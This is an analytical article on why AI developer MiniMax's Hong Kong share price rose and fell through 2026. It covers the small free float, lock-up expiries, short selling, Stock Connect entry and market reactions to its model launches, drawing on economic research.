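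## How few shares could be traded, and what happened when more could

On 16 February 2026, investors could trade only about 17 million of MiniMax's 313.6 million shares, roughly 5%. Lock-up agreements and exchange rules prevented holders of the rest from selling. The tradable shares were worth about HK$14.5 billion at that day's closing price, yet the price rise added HK$52 billion to MiniMax's market value. Many more shares reached the market later in the year, and short selling grew, so later prices help show how much scarcity raised the February price.

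### The free float in February

Almost everyone who owned MiniMax shares before the IPO was under a lock-up, so the free float came from the shares sold in the offering. MiniMax's *Global Offering* notice lists 25,389,220 shares before any options. The offer size adjustment option added 3.8 million, and the banks seem to have used the whole over-allotment option, which added another 4.4 million. The market value reported on the first morning implies that the company had 305.4 million shares in total, apparently before either option. By 13 March it had 313.6 million, an increase of 8.2 million that matches the two options combined.

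About half of the shares sold went to 14 cornerstone investors, who had agreed before the sale to buy fixed amounts and hold them for six months. They included Alibaba, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and the South Korean broker Mirae Asset, according to Zhitong Finance's *MINIMAX-WP (00100) offered shares from December 31 to January 6* (2025), which puts their total commitment at about US$350 million. Zhang gives HK$2.7 billion, which bought 16.4 million shares at HK$165. In millions of shares, the free float was therefore:

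**25.4 + 3.8 + 4.4 − 16.4 = 17.2**

That is 5.5% of the company. HSBC put the figure at 5%, according to *China's hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July* (Yu and Vishnoi, Bloomberg, 14 May). HSBC's figure may be lower because some other large buyers in the IPO also accepted lock-ups.

Hong Kong's listing rules use a much broader measure, the public float, which covers shares held by investors unconnected with the company, including shares they can't yet sell. A large public float therefore doesn't mean many shares can be traded. MiniMax's executive directors held 29% of the company, and Alibaba held 13.7%, above the 10% level at which the rules treat a shareholder as connected. That left a public float of up to 57%, more than ten times the free float. The exchange introduced new minimum public floats in August 2025, according to Howse Williams' *Consultation Conclusions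 on the Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery*.

Turnover on Friday 13 February was less than 1% of MiniMax's market value but about 16% of the value of its free float, the shares that could be traded. Monday's price rise added HK$2.9 billion to the value of those shares. It added another HK$49.5 billion to the value of shares whose holders could not sell at the new price.

### Why optimists set the price

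In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), the economist Edward Miller argued that when investors disagree about a share and pessimists can't easily sell it short, its price reflects the views of the most optimistic buyers. A pessimist who owns no shares can only stay out of the market, which doesn't lower the price.

Suppose ten investors can each afford ten shares of a company. The most optimistic thinks a share is worth HK$1,000, the next HK$900, and so on down to HK$100. Their average valuation is HK$550.

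| Situation | Shares that buyers must hold | Buyers needed | Highest price at which all the shares sell (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 shares tradable, no short selling | 20 | 2 | 900 |
| 20 shares tradable, and the three most pessimistic investors each sell ten short | 50 | 5 | 600 |
| 60 shares tradable, no short selling | 60 | 6 | 500 |

The price falls from HK$900 to HK$500 as the supply grows, although no investor has changed their mind about the company. The small supply also makes the price sensitive to a few people's opinions. If the two most optimistic investors tried a new model and raised their valuations by a quarter, the highest price at which all 20 shares would sell would also rise by a quarter, even if the other eight investors were unimpressed.

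Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong extended this argument in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006). In their model, investors will pay more than they think a share is worth if they expect to sell it later to someone more optimistic. This premium is larger when few shares are tradable, because fewer buyers are needed to absorb them. The model also predicts that such shares will trade more heavily, have larger price swings, and fall in price when lock-ups end, even if everyone knows the date.

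High prices normally attract sellers, but lock-ups barred MiniMax's founders and early backers from selling in February. The company couldn't sell new shares either, because Hong Kong generally bars a newly listed company from issuing more in its first six months. The only remaining sellers were holders of the free float and short sellers.

### Short selling in February and its cost

Investors in Hong Kong can short only stocks on the exchange's approved list, and they must borrow the shares first. The exchange revises this list every quarter, according to HKEX's *Market Turnover* page. HKEX says a recently listed stock can qualify if its public float has been worth at least HK$20 billion for 20 trading days in a row, counted from the second day of trading, and if its turnover has been high enough.

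MiniMax's 20 days ended on 6 February. Its public float, as the listing rules define it, was worth well over HK$20 billion, but the shares investors could actually trade were worth only about HK$10 billion even at the highest price of that period. On 10 February the exchange revised its short-selling list, adding 51 stocks with effect from Friday 13 February, the last session before the jump. Zhitong Finance's *The adjustment to the short-selling pool takes effect today* names nine of them in its text, but not MiniMax. MiniMax may have been among the other 42, so it remains uncertain whether investors could short it on 16 February.

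Lending records for Zhipu suggest little short selling of either stock at that time. EquiLend's *Market Flash on 2513 HK* (2026) reports that on 24 February short sellers had borrowed 0.3% of the Zhipu shares available to lend. Three trading days later the figure was 70%, and from the start of April it stayed above 90%. The pool was only 3.2 million shares, less than 1% of the company, and borrowing them cost about 30% of their value a year. If MiniMax followed the same pattern, pessimists played almost no part in setting its price on the 16th.

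Short selling of MiniMax was under way by April. GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* (2026) reports that more than 900,000 shares, worth HK$715 million, were sold short on 24 April, and fewer than 200,000 on 28 April. The 24 April figure is about 5% of the free float.

By mid-May, borrowing MiniMax shares cost about 39% of their value a year, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary, heavily traded stock, according to S3 Partners data cited by Yu and Vishnoi. There is no equivalent figure for February, but at the May rate, an investor who went short at the close on 16 February and held until 29 May would have paid roughly 11% in fees. Over that period the share price rose 14.5% within four days, but by 29 May it was HK$840, only HK$7 below where it started. An investor who went short on 29 May would have made more than 50% in two weeks and paid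 about 1.5% in fees.

There were few other ways to bet against MiniMax. In May, there were no futures or options on the shares. From late April, banks including JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley issued at least 26 call warrants on each of the two stocks, but hardly any put warrants. Call warrants let investors profit when a price rises, and put warrants when it falls. A bank that sells call warrants usually buys some of the shares to protect itself, so the warrants may have added to demand.

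Short positions made up less than 4% of MiniMax's shares in May, according to S&P Global data. Four percent of the company is 12.5 million shares, nearly three-quarters of the free float.

### The change of listing status in March

On 13 March the exchange stopped classing MiniMax as a pre-commercial company, which allowed some shareholders to sell sooner. Founders and key staff of a pre-commercial company must normally keep their shares for 24 months after listing, and specialist investors known as pathfinders must keep theirs for 12. For a commercial company, these periods are 12 and 6 months.

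MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* gives the new dates. The executive directors, who together held 91.5 million shares, could sell from January 2027. The pathfinders were companies belonging to the game developer miHoYo and funds connected with the investment firm IDG. Their 25.8 million shares would become free to trade in July 2026, enough on their own to more than double the February free float. According to the announcement, the pathfinders had also given voluntary lock-up undertakings.

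Careful investors could have worked out in February that the exchange would probably change MiniMax's status once the full-year accounts were out. A commercial company needs HK$250 million of annual revenue. MiniMax was only about 5% short of that in 2024, and its listing document showed more than HK$400 million for the first nine months of 2025.

MiniMax's shares were close to their 16 February price more than two months after the announcement, so investors didn't appear to treat the extra supply as urgent.

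### The fall from HK$840 to HK$396

The table shows the share price from the February jump to December. The closing prices for 8 July and 5 August are calculated from the next day's percentage change, and the 30 October price is calculated from the reported value of short positions.

| Period in 2026 | Price (HK$) | Change | Events affecting supply or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February to 29 May | 847 to 840 | −1% | Change of listing status |
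| 29 May to 12 June | 840 to 396 | −53% | Entry into the Hang Seng Tech Index |
| 12 to 18 June | 396 to 498 | +26% | – |
| 18 June to 8 July | 498 to about 363 | −27% | Last weeks of the lock-up |
| 9 July | about 363 to 297 | −18% | First day on which investors could sell unlocked shares |
| 9 July to 5 August | 297 to about 254 | −15% | Sale of new shares and convertible bonds |
| 5 August to 30 October | about 254 to 161 | −36% | Entry into Stock Connect |
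| 30 October to 7 December | 161 to 175 | +9% | – |

MiniMax lost more than half its value in the two weeks to 12 June, before any lock-up ended. In log terms, those two weeks account for 48% of the fall from HK$847 to HK$175.2. The general market explains little of the two-week loss, because the Hang Seng Tech Index was down only 8.4% over the previous month, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026).

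Both developers joined that index on 8 June, which should have helped their shares because funds that track an index must buy the stocks in it. But these funds need relatively few shares of a company with a small free float, because the index gives such companies a lower weight. An analyst's note dated 3 June, on the *MiniMax (100 HK)* page of the research website Smartkarma, called the index buying "constrained" and discussed the coming "lock-up expiry waves" and growing short positions.

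Those who blamed the lock-ups for the June fall could point to its timing, since anyone who held tradable shares and expected heavy selling in July had good reason to sell first. Prices also fall quickly when the free float is this small, because a few large sellers can use up the demand, just as a few large buyers could push the price up in February.

Yet the expiry dates had been public for months. MiniMax described the lock-ups in its listing document of 31 December 2025 and listed the new dates in March. If holders were going to sell before July, it is hard to see why they waited until June. In the model in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, a price can stay high as long as optimists hope to sell to someone else and pessimists can't short. This can explain why a known date might still bring the price down, but not why the fall began on 29 May.

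*From scarcity to execution*, an opinion article published by FT中文网, the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*, puts more weight on the business. It argues that blaming the lock-ups alone "oversimplifies the story", because most companies have a lock-up that ends six months after listing. What matters is whether the holders have a reason to sell. According to the article, investors had begun to ask how much money and time the developers would need to become profitable. MiniMax said in late May that it was considering a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market, and Zhipu announced a similar plan in early June. A sceptical investor may think that a company seeking new money five months after its IPO will keep needing more.

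Zhipu's fall supports the view that MiniMax's shares fell for reasons besides its lock-up. HSBC estimated that 65% of MiniMax's shares would become tradable in July, but only 6% of Zhipu's, with another 40% of Zhipu's to follow from January 2027. If fear of new supply had been the main cause, MiniMax should have fallen much further than Zhipu. But by 12 June MiniMax had lost 52.9% from its close on 29 May, while Zhipu was down 45% from its high that day.

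Several other developments could have hurt both companies. Moonshot AI, StepFun and Baichuan were planning their own listings, and HSBC's analysts wrote in May that these would "reduce the scarcity premium" for shares like MiniMax's. Caixin also lists a broker's note of 4 June on investors moving money into very large listings, and SpaceX went public on 12 June. MiniMax also released its M3 model around this time, so some investors may have been reacting to that.

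Neither explanation easily accounts for the partial recovery to HK$498 by 18 June. Buyers paid 26% more even though the lock-up expiry was a week closer and the company still needed money.

### How many shares came free in July

Reports of the July release gave very different totals. HSBC's 65% describes shares held by "cornerstone investors" and "employees", according to Yu and Vishnoi, but those groups alone can't account for it, because the cornerstone investors had bought only about 5% of the company. The share register gives a clearer answer:

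| Group | Shares (million) | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Already free to trade | 17.2 | 5% |
| Executive directors, locked until January 2027 | 91.5 | 29% |
| Everyone else | 204.9 | 65% |
| Total | 313.6 | 100% (after rounding) |

The 65% is therefore every share outside the free float and the directors' holdings. It includes the shares held by Alibaba and other pre-IPO investors, the cornerstone investors, and employees.

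The Hong Kong news service Now Finance reported on 6 July that MiniMax shares worth more than HK$53 billion would become tradable that week. At the previous closing price of about HK$346, this is 153 million shares, or 49% of the company. The estimate probably leaves out some holders with longer lock-ups, perhaps including the pathfinders, who gave voluntary undertakings. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) gave a total of US$11.5 billion, or about HK$90 billion. That appears to cover both companies and is close to the HK$99 billion total of Now Finance's figures for the two.

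So the estimates differ mainly in which early investors they count and whether they include Zhipu. On either the 49% or the 65% figure, the number of MiniMax shares that investors could trade rose at least tenfold. Not all of the holders wanted to sell. Alibaba, which had invested before the IPO and also bought as a cornerstone investor, might have had business reasons for keeping its stake.

### The first day of selling and the new shares

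The lock-ups ended on Wednesday 8 July. Now Finance reports that the shares fell 18% on Thursday and that MiniMax then announced a sale of new shares at HK$268, about 9.9% below Thursday's close.

Zhipu rose on the same Thursday. *Hong Kong stocks retreat as regional tech volatility offsets short covering* (Wu, 2026) reported a gain of more than 10% in a market that was otherwise falling, and Now Finance put the highest gain at over 20%. Zhipu was also adding to its supply of shares, by selling 19.8 million new ones at a 13% discount to raise more than HK$31 billion. General news about Chinese AI therefore can't explain why MiniMax fell. The most obvious difference between the companies that day was that far more MiniMax shares had just become tradable.

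Mainland Chinese investors could already buy Zhipu's shares through Stock Connect, but not yet MiniMax's. On the Thursday, they added HK$5.57 billion to their Zhipu holdings, more than for any other stock. This demand may explain some of the difference between the two companies' share prices, and Zhipu's small free float would have increased the effect of that buying on its price.

Researchers have found that share prices usually fall when lock-ups end. In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Laura Field and Gordon Hanka examined 1,948 American lock-ups from 1988 to 1997. Over the three days around the expiry, the shares lost 1.5% on average after adjusting for market movements, and trading volume rose permanently by about 40%. The falls were larger at companies backed by venture capital, as MiniMax was. The study suggests that an expiry can move the price even when the listing document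 gives its date, though the average loss was much smaller than MiniMax's 18%.

Internet shares in the late 1990s are a closer match. Many of the companies had small free floats, large losses and enthusiastic retail investors, and pessimists had trouble borrowing the shares. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson treated each lock-up expiry as a loosening of the limits on short selling. They found that internet shares trailed the market by as much as 33% on average over the following months, and they linked the collapse of 2000 to the exceptional number of lock-ups that ended around then. MiniMax's shares fell 52% between 8 July and 7 December. Much of the decline came in the months after the expiry, which fits the pattern they described, though one company's fall can't confirm their theory.

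The new shares added to the supply almost at once. On 14 July, MiniMax completed the sale of 35.6 million shares, more than it had sold in the whole IPO and twice the February free float. They made up 10.2% of the enlarged company and raised HK$9.5 billion before costs. At February's closing price of HK$847, MiniMax could have raised the same amount by selling only 11.3 million shares. The ban on issuing new shares in the first six months therefore led to much greater dilution for existing shareholders, assuming the February price would have held during such a sale.

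Two days later MiniMax issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which fall due in 2027 and pay no interest. Bondholders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, 25% above the price of the new shares. If they all did so, MiniMax would issue another 19.4 million shares. The exchange makes sense only if the shares trade above HK$335. At the 7 December price the 19.4 million shares would have been worth HK$3.4 billion, so bondholders would do better to ask for their HK$6.5 billion back, and MiniMax would need the cash to repay them.

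According to Now Finance, the company planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure, research and the worldwide launch of a product called Harness. Investors already worried about its spending could take this as confirmation. The July fall can't be put down entirely to a larger free float, since investors also learned something about the business from the fundraising.

### New buyers through Stock Connect

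On 6 August MiniMax joined Stock Connect, which opened its shares to mainland investors. The price rose by as much as 22.8% that day to HK$311.60, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026). The rise was nearly as large as the one on 16 February and took MiniMax's market value back above HK$100 billion.

The date of MiniMax's entry into Stock Connect was easy to predict. Companies with unequal voting rights normally have to wait six months after listing and then another 20 trading days. For MiniMax, that wait ended on 6 August. Investors who expected mainland buyers to pay more could have bought in July. The price still jumped, which is further evidence that a change in who can trade a share may move its price sharply without any new information about the company.

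The jump in August also shows that a move of this size doesn't require a small free float, since investors could by then trade at least ten times as many shares as in February. But there were also more possible buyers in August, so we can't tell from that rise how far the February price would have moved with a normal free float and the same buyers.

Mainland demand did not hold the price up for long. By 30 October the shares had fallen to HK$161, below the IPO price. It had also become easier to bet against them. In August, HKEX had introduced options on MiniMax in contracts of only 20 shares (HKEX, 2026), so an investor could buy a put option and profit from a fall without borrowing shares.

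Short positions had also grown. *Aggregated Reportable Short Positions of Specified Shares as of 30/10/2026* (2026), from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, records short positions in 16.3 million MiniMax shares, up from at most 12.5 million in May. The October total was almost equal to the entire free float in February, but less than a tenth of the shares that could trade by October.

### The wider decline in new listings

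The wider Hong Kong market also weakened between February and December, as MiniMax's shares became less scarce. China Money Network's *China Market Weakness Puts Hong Kong’s Biggest Stock Listings Underwater* (2026) reports that eight of the ten Hong Kong IPOs of more than US$1 billion in 2026 were below their offer prices by late November. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical equipment and had the year's largest listing, was down about 39%. The Hang Seng Index had lost 11.5% since the start of the year and more than 20% from its January high at one point in November.

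A worldwide fall in technology shares explains part of this. Companies had also raised US$98.1 billion in Hong Kong during the year through listings and share sales, which used up money that investors might otherwise have spent on shares like MiniMax's. Maxence Visseau, chief investment officer of the Dubai firm Arkevium Capital, said that issuers had "rushed to come to market while the AI trade was hot".

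MiniMax fell 79% from its 16 February close, far more than the market and about twice as much as Zhongji Innolight fell from its offer price. But at HK$175.2, MiniMax was still 6% above its IPO price. The investors who lost most had bought after the shares began trading, at prices set when about 17 million shares could be traded.

China Money Network also mentions that Anthropic's large American listing competed for investors' money. By late November, investors who wanted shares in a language model developer could buy Anthropic instead of MiniMax or Zhipu.

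## How markets responded to other model launches

MiniMax released at least six more models in 2026 after M2.5. Its shares rose after some releases and fell after others, so a new model didn't reliably produce a jump like February's. The table shows the share move on the first day investors could trade on each release, which is the next day for an evening launch. The exception is M3, for which it shows the fall over two weeks.

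| Release | Price per million tokens (input, output) | MiniMax shares | Index | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5, 12 February | US$0.30, US$1.20 | +14.6% | Hang Seng −0.9% | Zhipu's GLM-5 came out the day before |
| Speech and music models, 9 March | – | +23.8% | – | OpenClaw boom |
| M3, 1 June | Halved during June | −53% in two weeks | – | Billing dispute, lock-ups due to end in July |
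| H3 (multimodal), 31 July | – | Over +13% | – | – |
| M3.1 Flash, 19 October | 1 yuan, 4 yuan | Nearly −6% | Hang Seng Tech −1.5% | Zhipu fell over 6% |
| M4, 3 December | US$0.80, US$3.10 | +17.2% | Hang Seng Tech −1.4% | Shares had already risen 19% on rumours |

### OpenClaw and the record price in March

MiniMax's shares reached their highest price in March, when the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents that many developers had adopted, mattered more to the price than MiniMax's own new models. OpenClaw needs a language model to work, and it directly supported MiniMax's models, among others. Because agents use so many tokens, MiniMax could sell far more to an OpenClaw user than to someone asking a chatbot a few questions.

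MiniMax's shares rose 23.8% on Monday 9 March and another 22.4% on Tuesday, to HK$1,220, according to Jiang in *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally*. These gains imply a rise of just over half in two sessions, from a close of about HK$806 the previous Friday. Later that month the shares reached HK$1,330, 57% above their close on 16 February.

MiniMax released the speech model Voice Maker and the music model Music Maker that Monday. Jiang puts more weight on OpenClaw and also mentions MaxClaw, a cloud-based assistant that MiniMax built on OpenClaw and launched on 26 February. Kaiyuan Securities, a Chinese broker, argued that wider use of OpenClaw could increase demand for tokens, computing and cloud services. Speech and music models would have added little to that demand.

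The March rally followed real growth in use, which MiniMax announced on 2 March. But investors had known the usage figures for a week before the rally began, and the share price fell from HK$821 to about HK$806 that week. Those who bought on 9 March were probably responding to the excitement about OpenClaw, or to the rising price, rather than to anything new from MiniMax.

At HK$1,220, the company was worth about US$49 billion, or as much as 326 times its February ARR, up from 227 times on 16 February. By 29 May the price was back at HK$840, 37% below its peak, although revenue was still growing quickly. The shares had therefore lost their gain from OpenClaw before M3 came out.

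### M3, the billing change and the halved price

MiniMax released M3, its next flagship, on Monday 1 June. According to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, the later M4 has more than six times as many parameters as M3 and uses about three times as many for each token. These ratios imply that M3 had no more than about 460 billion parameters and used some 22 billion for each token, making it roughly twice the size of M2.5.

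On the day of the launch, MiniMax also began billing customers by the token instead of by the number of uses. Under the old system, it earned the same from a short question as from an agent task that ran to millions of tokens, although its computing costs rose with every token. The change made commercial sense for a company with a gross margin of 18%, but MiniMax handled it badly. Customers complained that they had received no notice, were using far more tokens than expected and quickly ran out of their monthly allowances, according to GMT8 Press' *HK Stock Market Move*.

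MiniMax apologised that evening, promised that existing users could continue without a weekly limit, and raised allowances as compensation. These concessions may have kept customers, but they also reduced what the company stood to gain from the change.

MiniMax then halved M3's price in June, and its shares also fell sharply around that time, according to Phoenix's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026). If M3 had earned the company's average gross margin before the cut, each dollar of sales would have cost about 82 cents to provide. After the cut, the same tokens would have brought in 50 cents and still cost about 82 cents. MiniMax would have needed much cheaper computing, not just more customers, to make money on them.

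In February, Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by about 30% and its shares soared. MiniMax's shares fell in June amid a billing dispute and a price cut. The dispute and the cut gave investors reason to doubt that the company could charge much for a new flagship, but they were not the only causes of the fall. Shareholders also knew that the lock-ups would end in July, and Zhipu's shares fell heavily too.

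MiniMax's shares rose 23.9% to HK$615.50 on 22 June, three weeks after M3's launch, while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 1.2%, according to 中金在线's *MiniMax单日大涨近24%，科创板扩围+开源M3双轮驱动* (2026). Subtracting the index's return gives an abnormal return of 25.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 24.4 points on 16 February.

中金在线 attributed the rise to both the open release of M3 and a policy to widen access to Shanghai's STAR Market, where MiniMax was considering a second listing. The policy news is the more convincing explanation, because investors had already had three weeks to judge M3. Zhipu, which had similar listing plans and nothing to gain from M3, reached its own record price of HK$2,980 on the same day. By 8 July, MiniMax's shares had fallen to about HK$363.

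### M3.1 Flash and the fall below the offer price

MiniMax released its next text model, M3.1 Flash, for coding and agent work on the evening of 19 October. 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 上线，性能全面加强* gives a price of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens, less than half of M3's. MiniMax said the model ran almost three times as fast as before and cut the cost of use by 70%. In the company's tests, it roughly matched DeepSeek's competing V4.1 Flash.

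Programmers had been using an early version since late September without knowing who made it. Under the name "Space Bunny", it topped the daily usage rankings at OpenRouter and OpenCode in three days, according to 信報's *AI丨火爆匿名模型「太空兔」 MiniMax認領*. It processed more than 200 trillion tokens, about as many as all of China used in a day and a half in March. MiniMax confirmed at the launch that the model was its own.

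Citi's analysts wrote that M3.1 Flash strengthened MiniMax's position and could help it earn more from developers and businesses, and Jefferies praised the model's abilities and value for money, according to 金融界's *MiniMax发布新一代Flash模型* (2026). MiniMax's shares opened higher on 20 October, then dropped by as much as 6.2%, to HK$170.08, and closed nearly 6% down.

M2.5 had also reached the top of OpenRouter's rankings, and investors had bought the shares heavily. In October, a similar ranking did not keep the shares from falling. Some investors may have guessed who was behind Space Bunny and bought earlier, which would have left little news for launch day. 证券时报's *港股收评* reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index also fell, by 1.5%, and that Zhipu fell more than 6%. MiniMax did no worse than Zhipu, its closest rival, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of M3.1 Flash.

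On Thursday 22 October, MiniMax closed below its offer price of HK$165 for the first time. It fell 6.5% to HK$160.70, after touching HK$158.10, according to 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026). The article noted that MiniMax had not released a highly intelligent model for a long time and that technology shares were falling worldwide. Phoenix blamed the fall on stronger competition, high costs and slow progress in making money. Chinese rivals kept releasing cheap models, while OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices sharply.

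The market-wide fall explains most of that Thursday's loss. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 5% to its lowest level since September 2024 after rumours set off indiscriminate selling, according to 中金在线's *港股收评* (2026). MiniMax lost only about 1.5 points more than the index. Zhipu fell 7.1%, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！* (2026), and 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) names several other recently listed companies that lost more than 10%. Competition and price cuts better explain why the shares had already dropped to HK$172 by Wednesday.

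MiniMax's shares fell another 13.8% on 25 November to close at a record low of HK$87.40, according to 证券时报. That was 47% below the offer price and 90% below the close on 16 February. Three days earlier, MiniMax had published research in which an internal model found previously unknown flaws in modern encryption schemes and turned theoretical attacks into ones that took seconds or minutes. The shares fell despite this sign that MiniMax was preparing a much stronger model.

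### M4 and the December rebound

M4 was a far larger step than M3.1 Flash. It has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token, compared with 230 billion and 10 billion for M2.5. It handles images as well as text and can process up to a million tokens at once. In MiniMax's tests, M4 ranked first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 scores but trailed the best closed foreign models, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). MiniMax planned to publish the weights within weeks, after safety tests.

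MiniMax priced M4 at US$0.80 per million input tokens and US$3.10 per million output tokens. Customers in China pay 5 yuan and 20 yuan, five times as much as for M3.1 Flash. After a year of price cuts by its competitors, MiniMax was betting that some customers would pay more for a better model.

The higher price may not bring a higher profit. M4 costs about 2.6 times as much as M2.5 but uses 6.6 times as many parameters for each token. MiniMax offset some of the extra computation by redesigning the attention layers, which relate each token to the text before it. The new design needs about a quarter as much memory per token as the previous one.

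MiniMax also adapted M4 to run on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba, which could make it less dependent on scarce Nvidia hardware. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) cautions that this applies only to running the model for customers, because MiniMax had not trained M4 on those chips. The company reported that M4 on a Huawei chip produced three times as much output per chip as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 on a more powerful Nvidia chip. The test used different models as well as different chips, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better.

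Much of the rise in MiniMax's shares came before it launched M4. On the afternoon of Thursday 3 December, a social media post set off speculation about a new model, according to headlines listed with 信報's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*. The shares closed more than 19% higher at HK$132.60 (刘, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, 2026), while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 0.6% (第一财经, *港股收盘丨恒指跌0.56% MINIMAX涨超19%*, 2026). MiniMax announced M4 that evening.

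On Friday the shares rose by as much as 48%, implying a price of about HK$196. The gain shrank to 27% by the midday break and 17% by the close, at HK$155.40, about a fifth below the peak. 金融界's *港股收评* (2026) reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 1.4%. Zhipu rose by more than 19% in early trading but later traded below Thursday's close for a time.

Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares that Friday, about a quarter of the company's market value. On 13 February, before most of the lock-ups ended, they had traded less than 1% of its value. As on the day MiniMax joined Stock Connect, the price moved sharply even though investors had plenty of shares to trade.

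Log returns show how much of the recovery came after the announcement:

| Period | Price (HK$) | Log return | Part of the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November to 2 December | 87.40 to about 111 | 0.24 | 42% |
| 3 December, before the launch | about 111 to 132.60 | 0.18 | 31% |
| 4 December, after the launch | 132.60 to 155.40 | 0.16 | 28% |

The largest part of the recovery came before 3 December, when technology shares in general were recovering. Thursday's gain was also partly due to M4, because buyers were anticipating the model. Even so, M4 accounts for at most about three-fifths of the recovery up to that Friday.

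For people who had bought at the close on 16 February, the rebound made little difference:

**(847 − 155.40) ÷ 847 = 82%**

They had still lost 82% of their money. By then MiniMax was selling a much stronger model than M2.5, yet investors valued the company at only about HK$55 billion.

### Yan Junjie's account of M3's failure

At a company event on 6 December, Yan said that only one department had been working on language models when MiniMax developed M3, and that the team soon realised the whole company needed to take part. Yicai reports that MiniMax spent the next five months changing its organisation, technology and infrastructure to catch up.

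He also said Chinese models in general had progressed more slowly because their base models were too small and Chinese developers were not as good at reinforcement learning as their foreign competitors. MiniMax finished most of M4's initial training about two months before the launch and then concentrated on reinforcement learning, running 30 to 40 models or experiments at a time. Yan gave M4 only 50 out of 100.

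According to Yan, MiniMax had begun designing M4 around December 2025, after concluding that harder problems required much larger models. When investors bought the shares in February because of M2.5, MiniMax knew it still lacked the computing power, architecture and data to build such a model. Investors couldn't have known that M4 would take until December, or that M3 would disappoint customers first.

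Yan's explanation leaves out the billing dispute and the price cut. A founder may find it easier to discuss a technical problem his new product has solved than a commercial problem it might not solve. When asked about the share price, Yan said he could not control it and that the company could only build good products.

### Studies of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other releases

Economists have studied how markets react to AI releases across many companies or several releases. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of each American listed company's work generative AI could do, then compared the most and least exposed companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the following two weeks, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more a day than shares in the least exposed,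 or roughly 4 points more in total.

Comparing large groups of companies reduces the chance that unrelated news about one of them will distort the result. It also makes the effect look small next to MiniMax's gains. Most of the companies in the study would use AI rather than sell it, and a chatbot's launch changed their prospects much less than a new model can change those of a small developer.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bonds instead of shares in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term bond yields, the returns buyers get at current prices, fell on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Long-term yields partly reflect how fast investors expect the economy to grow, so they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that AI would soon bring much faster growth.

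Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or come to think that extreme outcomes such as human extinction or an economy without scarcity were less likely. Even a good model can have this effect, because prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors expected. The same reasoning applies to a single developer. M3.1 Flash was faster and cheaper than its predecessor, but shareholders waiting for a new flagship could still have found it disappointing.

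Markets can take days to react to a model launch. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, the fifth American trading session after the release. Nvidia lost almost US$600 billion in market value that day. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell about 3%, so Nvidia's abnormal return relative to the index was around −14 percentage points.

Nvidia was one of the most heavily traded companies in the world, and short sellers could borrow its shares easily, so a delayed and very large move doesn't require a small free float. The R1 case makes it more plausible that investors in MiniMax were still absorbing the news about M2.5 in the third session. It doesn't show whether they judged it correctly. Nvidia's shares recovered the whole loss within months, as demand for its chips kept growing.

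### How much a few launches can show

Only three of MiniMax's text model launches in the table have a clear first-day return: M2.5, M3.1 Flash and M4. Subtracting the Hang Seng Index's return gives abnormal returns of about 15.5, −4.6 and 18.4 percentage points, an average of 9.8. The standard deviation, which measures how far the results spread around their average, is 12.5 points. With three observations, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

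**9.8 ± 4.30 × 12.5 ÷ √3 = −21 to +41 percentage points**

The data are therefore compatible with a large positive effect, a large negative effect or no effect. Including M3 would probably lower the average, but M3's effect would be hard to measure because so much else was happening in June.

MiniMax's shares also moved this much on days when it released nothing. They fell more than 12% on 15 October, when Zhipu lost more than 10%, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026). On 27 November, MiniMax and Zhipu were both up more than 20% in the afternoon. Caixin reported that day that Apple had removed a MiniMax chat app from its store over pornographic content, but this is very unlikely to have caused the rise.

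Expectations also make the launch dates less useful. On 31 August, Huatai Securities predicted that MiniMax would release a model with as many as three trillion parameters in September or October, and the shares rose 12% to HK$338, according to 钛媒体's *MINIMAX涨幅扩大至12%*. The prediction described M4 well, except for the date. Some investors had therefore bought shares expecting such a model three months before it appeared, paying more than twice the share price on the day after its launch.

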